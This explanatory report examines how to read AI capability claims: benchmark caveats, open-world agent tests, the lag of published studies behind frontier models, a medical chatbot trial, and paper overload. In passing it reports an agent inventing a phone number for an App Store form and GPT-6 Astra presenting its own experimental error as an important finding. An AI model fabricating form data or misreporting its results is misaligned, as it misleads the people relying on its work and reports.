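OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the time per task alongside scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so readers can see that Astra both scored higher and worked faster than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to compare with earlier results. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, points out that OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The older models in OpenAI's chart did not have it, so the improvement over them comes partly from the adapter. The 99.9% may still reflect normal use well if the finished product also preserves reasoning.

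To compare how often models cause unintended harm while operating a computer, OpenAI ran them all in the same generic harness. The harness left out protections that OpenAI's own products normally have, such as automatic review of the model's actions. That is fair for comparing models, but a customer who wants to know how the product behaves needs a test with the protections on.

Amin found that developers report most scores for frontier systems themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. A score cited in the first weeks after a release therefore often needs the qualifier "according to the developer".

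### Giving AI a real job

Benchmarks can make AI look better than it is, since companies can train models on tasks that a computer can grade. They can also make it look worse, because a capable agent may fail a task when a website blocks it or the budget runs out.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a different kind of test, the open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one long, realistic task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and study the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

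The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only one was the agent's fault, when it lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

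The record also showed problems that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown. The agent made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, because two attempts by the same agent may differ more than attempts by two different agents. The tests are best suited to early warning. For example, if one agent can get an app into the App Store for $25 plus waiting time, Apple should expect many more submissions.

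Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Graders held the models to the same standards as Epoch AI's employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

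Those models weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the tested models. A manager who received that report would have to find the mistake and have the experiment repeated.

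*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, in which no model again met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. That gap is a good reason to check how models perform on real work before choosing one.

But AI fails every task in the test partly because of how Epoch AI maintains it. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, the remaining ones will always look difficult, so the list of removed tasks is as informative as the scores.

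### Failing easy questions

Strong models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question several times.

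The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

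The researchers also began each group with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026, so these scores don't measure how often AI fails at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A clinic that wants AI to read forms, for instance, should test the model on its own scans, even if the model does well at mathematics.

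### What outsiders can't test

AI companies have internal models that nobody else can use. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, a major result about a famous logic problem, and credited an internal Claude model with finding the core of the algorithm. Outsiders could not test that model themselves. Tests of public models therefore show only the minimum that AI can do, and an internal model might be able to do a task that no public model has done.

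Companies sometimes restrict a version of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. If Fable refuses a security task, that is because of its safeguards, and Mythos may well be able to do the task.

A product may also send a request to a different model than the user expects. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller version took over. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" the same question on the same afternoon and get answers from different models. A test is fairer if the user selects a specific model by hand or uses the API.

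Companies sometimes update models without announcing it, and they retire old ones, so anyone who wants to rely on a result later should save the prompt, the answer, the model's full name, the settings and the date. With the prompt saved, repeating the test on a current model takes minutes.

### What most people use

Most people form their picture of AI from the default model in whatever product they use. In August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 plan. By then reasoning models had been available for almost a year and held the top scores on difficult tests, yet most ChatGPT users rarely or never used one. These shares have probably changed a great deal since then.

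Price still limits ordinary users' access to the strongest systems. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison from September, concluded that a $20-a-month subscription did not allow normal use of either model. Anthropic has since made Fable cheaper, so that finding also needs rechecking.

Even people with access to the best model may not notice that it is better. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judges it not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Someone who uses AI for recipes and emails could therefore switch to the strongest public model and reasonably conclude that little has changed. Using AI more often won't necessarily correct that impression, because frequent users may still ask only for things that older models could do. Near-daily use has more than doubled,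 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

Surveys measure how people use AI and feel about it more than whether they know what it can do. The Pew Research Center did test knowledge in a survey published in February 2023, and 30% of US adults recognised all six of its examples of AI in everyday life. The examples included product recommendations and spam filters, so a perfect score didn't measure knowledge of language models. To measure awareness of current abilities, a pollster would have to ask about tasks such as publishing an app, and replace the questions as often as benchmark makers replace theirs.

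### An example: can AI do freelance work?

Suppose a reporter asks on 5 December 2026 whether AI can do the jobs companies give to freelance designers, animators and analysts. The strongest public systems on that date include Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Remote Labor Index is a suitable test. It contains 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The test is far from saturated. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 and that Fable 5 scored 15.8% about eight months later. The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

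The newer models also had a better harness than the earlier ones, so the sixfold rise doesn't come from the models alone. But the choice of model still mattered a lot at the time of the later test, since Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The test uses real work, but it leaves out newer models. Fable 5 is two versions older than Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI's staff test suggests that models have since improved at office work without reaching a professional standard. The reporter could write: "In mid-2026, the best AI agent tested matched professionals on about 16% of 240 freelance projects. Newer models probably do better, but most such jobs still appear to need a person." For a single type of job, a company can get a better answer by giving a current model a few past projects and having someone judge the results without knowing who made them.

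### Common mistakes

- Quoting a benchmark's launch score as if it were current. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cited 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index, months after Fable 5 had scored about 16%.
- Leaving out the version of a leaderboard. Le Recul found that comparisons published in September had Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on a well-known index. Those scores came from an outdated version, and on the current one the two models were level at 53.
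- Comparing a new model at its highest setting with an old one at its default. Some of the difference is then extra computing time, which the old model might have used well too.
- Turning one attempt into a general rule. A single success doesn't show that a model is reliable, and a single failure may be due to a poor prompt or a blocked website.
- Writing "AI can't" after trying a free chatbot, without giving its name or the date.

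## Judging whether a published study is still current

Anyone can try a few questions on a current model, but finding out whether patients make better decisions with its help takes hundreds of participants and many months. For questions like that, people have to rely on published studies, most of which tested models that now have newer successors. Some of an old study's conclusions may no longer apply to the systems people use now, even if they were correct for the models it tested.

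### How old the tested models are

Four audits in 2026 measured the delay, using two metrics. Model age is the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tests it. The frontier gap is the difference in ECI, the capability index described earlier, between the best model a study tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

The median model age in Gabashvili's sample of 1,845 publications was 474 days. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026 (up to late November).

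*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, covers 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research. The researchers could calculate a model age for about half of the records, because these named a datable model in the title or abstract. The average age rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026. Kim and colleagues, whom Gabashvili cites, found a similar figure, a median of 14.2 months in 5,343 medical papers, and the health-related part of Gabashvili's own sample had the same median.

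Iacono hand-picked the 40 studies in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* to cover many kinds of task. The median model age was 281 days overall, 395 for the 25 journal articles and 56 for the 14 preprints. The sample is too small and selective to show what is typical, and Gabashvili's median for preprints was almost four times as high. A recent preprint can also test an old model. Three preprints in Iacono's sample went online on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

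*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, is the largest audit and the only one to measure capability. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They could calculate a frontier gap for 12,668 of these. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and the gap widened by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months of progress behind the best one available.

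| Audit | Sample | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | 1,845 publications in many fields | Median model age | 474 days; roughly level since 2024 or 2025 |
| *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* | 5,775 medical records with a computable age | Average model age | Up from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters in just over three years |
| *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* | 40 hand-picked studies | Median model age | 281 days |
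| *Frontier Lag* | 12,668 papers with a computable gap | Median frontier gap | 10.45 points, widening by 4.07 a year |

### Most of the test dates are assumptions

Calculating a frontier gap requires knowing when the researchers ran their tests, but researchers rarely report this date. Gringras and Salahshoor found it in only 18.4% of the full texts they could analyse. For all other papers, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. More than 90% of the gaps in their main result depend on this assumption.

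The estimated gap depends heavily on when the tests took place. If they took place on the day of publication, the median gap would be 14.84 points and would widen by 6.03 points a year. If they took place a year earlier, the median gap would be 3.83 points and would widen by 1.83 points a year. In the 746 papers that stated their test dates and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so the gap could be larger in other papers.

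Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that papers identifying their model only as "ChatGPT" had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. Excluding these papers lowers the median gap to 7.49 points, and assuming they all used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21. They found the actual model in the full text of 189 papers. In 119 of them it was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in none was it further away. Correcting those 189 papers left the overall median unchanged, but the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

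Two people checked a sample of the coding by hand and agreed on a paper's main model less often than the study's plan required. The plan called for stopping at that point, but the study continued. Other ways of choosing among the models a paper lists give medians from 10.45 to 14.01.

The gap stays above zero under all these assumptions and on two other capability scales, so it is well established that the typical paper tests a weaker model than the best one available. The figure of 10 points is much less certain.

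### Level in days, widening in points

Gabashvili's model ages have hardly changed since 2024 or 2025, while the frontier gap in *Frontier Lag* has grown. These findings are compatible because a faster-moving frontier makes more progress in the same number of days. Suppose that studies always test models that are 540 days old at publication. In that time, a frontier that gains 8 points a year moves about 12 points, and one that gains 15 points a year moves about 22. Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace almost doubled in 2024, so studies that tested models of the same age as before would still have fallen further behind in capability.

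Papers published in 2024 had a median frontier gap of 2.21 points, compared with 12.63 for papers from 2023 and 14.01 for those from 2025 and 2026. GPT-4 had led the ECI for about a year, so anyone who tested it during that year was testing the best public model. The widening of 4.07 points a year is therefore the slope of a straight line fitted to gaps that first fell and then rose.

This doesn't explain why the medical audit found model age still rising, since it also measured time. The difference is probably partly because Bin Tareaf and colleagues used an average and Gabashvili used a median. A minority of studies with very old models can raise an average without moving the median. In Gabashvili's sample, a tenth of publications tested models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026, while the median age fell slightly. The medical audit also includes 2,070 records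 that name GPT-3.5 or just "ChatGPT", with a median age of eight quarters, whereas Gabashvili left out papers that did not identify the model well enough.

Neither trend is exact. Much of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and no study in 2023 could test a two-year-old version. Gabashvili also found nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers through earlier reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers through new searches, so the small fall in 2026 may reflect the change in method.

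Models can be replaced faster even when the age of the models in published studies stays the same. Among publications whose model had an identifiable successor, the share that came out after the successor's release rose from 68.9% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

### Slow review, model choice and missing settings

Peer review accounts for the smaller part of the delay. For 80.6% of the journal articles published after their model had a successor, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. Gabashvili also compared articles that used the newest models with those that used the oldest. The average difference in model age was 719 days, and 84% of it had built up before submission.

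Researchers also choose old models. The median randomised trial in the medical audit tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model, rather than the length of the research, explains the difference. They found that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. When they looked only at families that were still receiving new releases, the trials were no further behind than other studies.

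That conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because it relies on 22 trials. The method also assumes that each study used the newest release of a model family available when the study was published. A trial that ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would count as a test of a later version, so the figures would leave out its delay. And a trial that started in 2023 with a current model could easily end after the developer had discontinued it. The audit would attribute that to model choice, even though the cause was a slow trial. Model choice probably matters, but these data can't separate its effect from that of slow trials.

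*Frontier Lag* offers clearer evidence that researchers sometimes choose weaker models. In 4,014 papers, they tested a model even though the same company already offered a stronger one from about the same time, for example GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Slow publication can't explain that. The size of the difference is uncertain because nearly two thirds of these cases involve one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that cost and access play a part but did not measure either.

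Testing a cheaper model can be sensible, as when a school plans to give every pupil a free chatbot and needs to know how the free version performs. The problem is when the paper's conclusion doesn't say which version was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication.

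Missing settings are harder to deal with, because a reader can't correct for what a paper doesn't report. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that could use tools reported whether the model had any, and only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine handicaps each leave a model with 90% of its performance, and their effects multiply, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a programming benchmark on which a score of 80.8% falls to 9.9% in nine steps. They had direct measurements for only three of the steps, each of which also involved a change of model, so the example shows how losses multiply but not how large they usually are.

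*Frontier Lag* found no good evidence that critics of AI test weaker models, which would be more likely to fail. Papers with negative conclusions had about the same frontier gap as those with positive ones. The audit didn't repeat any tests, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model.

### Which conclusions go out of date

Iacono uses the term "claim currency" to mean how well a conclusion is still supported after the models and products have changed. The idea is to judge each conclusion separately rather than call a whole paper current or outdated, because some kinds of conclusions go out of date faster than others.

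| Kind of conclusion | Example | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do, or which model is best | "AI can't pass this exam" | Fast; one new model can overturn it |
| How a product behaves | Refusals, speed, price, response to a distressed user | Fast; an update can change it without a new model name |
| How a model goes wrong | Overconfidence, sensitivity to wording | Varies; the pattern may last even if errors become rarer |
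| What happens to people and institutions | Trust, learning, changes in a hospital's routine | Often slowly, unless the effect depends on how good the model was |

Iacono proposes this classification but has not tested it against data. The cases elsewhere in this report fit it fairly well. ChatGPT's responses to delusional users changed completely in under two months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in eight months. Findings about people have been retested less often, partly because repeating the studies costs so much.

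Findings that an AI model can't do something deserve particular suspicion, because newer models may be able to do it. Successes are usually safer to rely on. If a model from 2024 could summarise a contract, the best models of 2026 almost certainly can too. This rule is less reliable for behaviour than for ability, since a company may deliberately make a newer model refuse something that an older one did.

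### From days to capability

A model age in days gives little sense of what has changed. The doubling formula for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, allows a rough conversion:

growth = 2^(model age / doubling time)

When a study with Iacono's median lag of 281 days appears, the best models can handle tasks roughly 2.5 to 6.4 times as long as the best models could when the study's newest model came out. The lower figure assumes that task length doubles every seven months (213 days), which gives 2^1.32, and the higher figure assumes that it doubles every 105 days, which gives 2^2.68. For Gabashvili's median of 474 days, the range is about 4.7 to 23.

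These are software tasks, and medical advice or legal reasoning may not improve at the same rate. The formula also describes only the strongest models available at each date. A study that tested a cheap model started from a lower level of ability, and a reader whose own chatbot is not the strongest one will benefit less from newer releases. The conversion is best used as a warning that a finding may be out of date. After nine months, a claim that AI can't complete some long programming task needs retesting, whichever doubling time is right.

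### An example: asking a chatbot about symptoms

A widely reported study of medical advice shows how conclusions from the same experiment can age differently. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 9 February 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms.

The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed (The Express Tribune, 2026). Nearly 1,300 UK adults took part. According to dhart31's notes on the paper, the researchers assigned 340 to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group without these chatbots. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital (Bangor University, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots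 giving medical advice*, 2026).

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. They did no better than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) adds that small changes in a question's wording sometimes led to dramatically different advice, and that the researchers judged none of the three models ready for direct patient care.

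Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, objected that the study covered only these three models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, which reports his objection, notes that OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by the time the study came out. Roose was right about the dates, since GPT-4o, the newest of the three, was 637 days old at publication. That is about 21 months, the same as the median for randomised trials in the medical audit.

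More medical knowledge in the models would hardly have helped people identify their condition. The models were already right 94.9% of the time on their own, so even a perfect model could add only about five percentage points. The models had more room to improve at choosing what to do, where they were right only 56.3% of the time on their own. A newer model might well give better advice on whether to call an ambulance.

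The largest loss came in the conversation between person and chatbot. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the models had the knowledge but people struggled to get useful advice out of them. Participants often left out information that the chatbot needed. Newer models may be better at drawing it out. OpenAI says its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the study, according to gutsandgrowth's *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026), a medical blog post that quotes the Times report. That figure is directly relevant, but it comes from the company and doesn't show that people make better decisions. They may still answer the follow-up question poorly or misunderstand the advice.

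The specific percentages therefore apply to the chatbots of 2024, and citing them as the accuracy of "AI health advice" at the end of 2026 goes beyond the evidence. The study also found that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do with it. That lesson should last longer, and it probably isn't peculiar to one product, since the study tested models from three companies. Newer models may converse well enough to have closed much of the gap between their own scores and their users' results, but only a new trial with ordinary users can settle that.

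Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. An AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

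These results are strong evidence that an AI system can gather information and reach a diagnosis. They also make it more plausible that a newer chatbot would ask patients the right questions. But real patients can forget to mention a symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore the advice, and simulated cases leave this out. Microsoft compared its system with physicians, while the Oxford trial compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. MAI-DxO is also specially built, so even a trial of it with real patients would not directly show how well people do with an ordinary chatbot.

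### A checklist for readers

1. Find the exact models and the dates of the tests. If the paper gives no date, the tests of its newest model normally fall between that model's release and the day the journal received the manuscript. Many journals print the second date on the article.
2. Look up the best public model at that time, and check whether the same company offered a stronger one than the authors chose. Gringras and Salahshoor have built a website, FRONTIERLAG, that estimates the gap from an article's DOI, its permanent identifier. For papers without a stated date, it has the same weakness as their audit.
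3. Check the settings. If a paper on a reasoning model doesn't say whether reasoning was on, a low score may reflect the test more than the model.
4. Compare the conclusion with the methods. If the abstract says "AI" and the methods say "GPT-3.5", read every general statement as one about GPT-3.5.
5. Decide what kind of conclusion it is. A ranking or a "can't" needs recent evidence, while a finding about how people behave may not.
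6. Search for a newer study of the same question. If the paper includes its test questions, try a few of the hardest on a current model. A handful of answers won't replace the study, but they can show that an old "can't" has become false.
7. Report the result in the past tense, with the model's name and the date. For the health-advice study, that could be: "In a trial of three chatbots from 2024, people who used them did no better than people who used other methods."

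### What authors and journals could do

Better reporting is the easiest remedy. *Frontier Lag* proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a language model. The items include the exact version, test dates, reasoning mode, tools, prompts and number of runs. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the model version, whether it claims to represent the frontier or some other class of model, or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences.

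The proposal isn't finished. The separate specification and the journal template use a different rule, which requires papers to give the version and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the conflict but have not resolved it. The audit is a good argument for requiring the date, since its main result varies from 3.83 to 14.84 points depending on the assumed test dates.

Reporting rules don't guarantee that a paper will state which version of a model was tested. CONSORT-AI, a standard for reporting clinical trials of AI, has asked for the version since 2020, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found version details for only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so the full texts may include these details much more often. Ko and colleagues, whose work *Frontier Lag* cites, checked 159 medical papers in leading journals and found that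 96.9% gave the version but only 50.9% gave the date when the researchers queried the model.

Iacono proposes a similar record called Model Facts and adds two steps after testing. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a short note listing major new releases and the conclusions they might affect, which needs no new experiment. For important claims that are likely to change, authors would also choose a small set of cases in advance, such as the hardest or most safety-critical ones, and run them on a newer model. They would publish the new results next to the original ones, whatever the outcome. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies had clearly done anything of this kind.

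Nobody yet knows whether such small reruns predict the results of a full repeat. Their usefulness also depends on what the study measured. Giving the ten medical scenarios to a new model would be quick, but the old models already did well on most of that test. Repeating the part with human participants would take about 640 people, if the study tested one new model against a control group and kept the original group sizes.

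Authors also can't report details that a provider doesn't disclose. Iacono filled in Model Facts for his own article, which he wrote with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT, but had to leave the exact version blank because ChatGPT doesn't show it. Access to the strongest models also costs money. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for it but have not estimated how much that would narrow the gap.

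For clinical trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part. Researchers would specify the newest model when they register the trial, or plan from the start to switch to newer ones. That would keep the trial closer to current practice, but if the model changes during the trial, each version is tested on fewer patients, and an average improvement across versions could hide harm from one of them. Ethics committees might also want to approve each change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had not tried this design when they proposed it.

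Reviews of many studies are even further out of date, because they add their own delay to that of the studies they include. In the medical audit, the models named in reviews were about 3.5 quarters older than those named in ordinary empirical studies. A living review, which researchers update as new studies appear, removes the delay that the review adds. Bin Tareaf and colleagues have published code that repeats their search and rebuilds all their results, but someone still has to update the list of models and release dates by hand and judge whether new studies are any good.

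Chew (2026), in *Our AI-Powered Discoveries Are Trapped in a Predigital System*, wants to replace the fixed article with a record that links data, methods and reviews, with a date for each change. Gabashvili proposes that researchers release dated results and code before peer review ends. Neither proposal has been tested. Gabashvili also warns against judging a study's quality by the age of the model it tested, because that would discourage researchers from repeating earlier work. Checking whether a 2024 result was right requires testing the same 2024 model again, which is possible only if the provider still offers it.

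## Sifting more papers than anyone can read

Checking one study against that list might take half an hour, and the reader first has to find a study worth checking. Finding one has become harder because researchers now write far more papers than anyone can read, and AI tools help them write even more.

### What one person can read

Most AI researchers post their preprints on arXiv, a free online archive. Its computer science listing, *Authors and titles for January 2026*, had 10,471 entries by the 28th, or about 370 a day. Not all of them concern AI, but spending one minute on each abstract would take more than six hours a day, including weekends.

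The three largest machine-learning conferences also receive more papers than anyone can read. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355. ICML (2026) received 24,661 and accepted 6,552. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2026 it accepted 7,896 papers for its main track, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). Together, the three conferences accepted 19,803 papers in 2026. Adding up their submissions would count some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

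If reading a paper properly takes two hours, someone who read for 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, would need more than 20 years to read those 19,803 papers. Someone with five hours a week would read 120 in a year, or 0.6% of them.

Nobody needs to read every paper, but it is hard to know which ones to read. In *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, Billard, Detry and colleagues tried to cover a single subfield of robotics, teaching robots by demonstration. They assessed more than 300 papers from 2024 and judged only about 20% of them highly notable. At two hours each, 300 papers would take 600 hours to read, but the best 60 would take only 120. A reader with five hours a week could finish those 60 in less than half a year.

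### Easier writing, weaker signals

Readers used to judge a paper partly by its writing, since a careful, well-argued text suggested careful work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still holds, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024.

The researchers first identified who was using AI to write. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first later abstract that looked enough like the rewritten ones. They then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of AI use. It rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv, a biology archive, and 60% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions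 gained most, with increases of 43% to 89% depending on the archive, probably because writing in English had taken them more time.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. An author who writes many papers in one year has more chances to produce an abstract that the detector flags, so a productive year can look like an effect of using AI. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily. The productivity analysis left out the core fields of AI research to avoid mistaking the AI boom for an effect of writing tools, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to machine learning.

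The finding about quality is more relevant to AI papers. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for manuscripts without signs of AI help, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Complex prose had become a slight warning sign in AI-assisted texts, but readers usually can't tell which texts those are.

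Invented references are a better warning sign, because anyone can check them. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran software that looked up every reference in the submissions. The software often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference.

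### Do more papers mean faster progress?

A larger literature would be worth the trouble if it made a field advance faster. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, using 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Within each field, they compared years with few papers to years with many, looking at how citations were spread and how much the list of most-cited papers changed.

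In large fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers rarely climbed it gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any one to gain attention.

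They also used a measure of disruption, which asks whether later authors cite a new paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, n₂ the number that cite both it and its sources, and n₃ the number that cite only the sources. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, D is 0.4. Papers in larger fields tended to score lower.

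This part of the evidence is now less secure. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, examined the related claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive. Databases often lack the reference lists of older papers. If a paper has no recorded references, n₂ and n₃ are both zero and D is 1, its highest value, so older science looks more disruptive than it was. Fields have grown while databases have improved, so the same error could affect comparisons by field size. It would not explain why citations are more concentrated in large fields.

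Later studies suggest that AI tools can narrow the topics scientists study but broaden what they cite. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted work covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, Evans warns that science could settle too early on established approaches. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI for writing cited slightly newer and less famous work, and more books. These results are compatible because Hao's group mostly studied AI as a research method, which works best where data are plentiful, while a chatbot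 used for writing can find obscure references in any subject.

AI is a difficult case for Chu and Evans because its systems improved very quickly between 2020 and 2025, even as NeurIPS submissions more than doubled. But engineers can still build better systems on the ideas in a fixed list of famous papers, and companies publish only part of what they learn. The study gives good reason to doubt that twice as many papers bring twice as many new ideas. It can't show how fast the technology advances, and its data end well before ChatGPT's release.

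### Too few reviewers

Conferences rely on peer review to choose among submissions. In a post explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR says reviewers judge both a paper's correctness and its importance. Correctness is mostly objective, but checking it can take an enormous amount of work. Importance depends on the taste of the research community. Both judgments require experts, and a field with many more newcomers than experts runs short of them.

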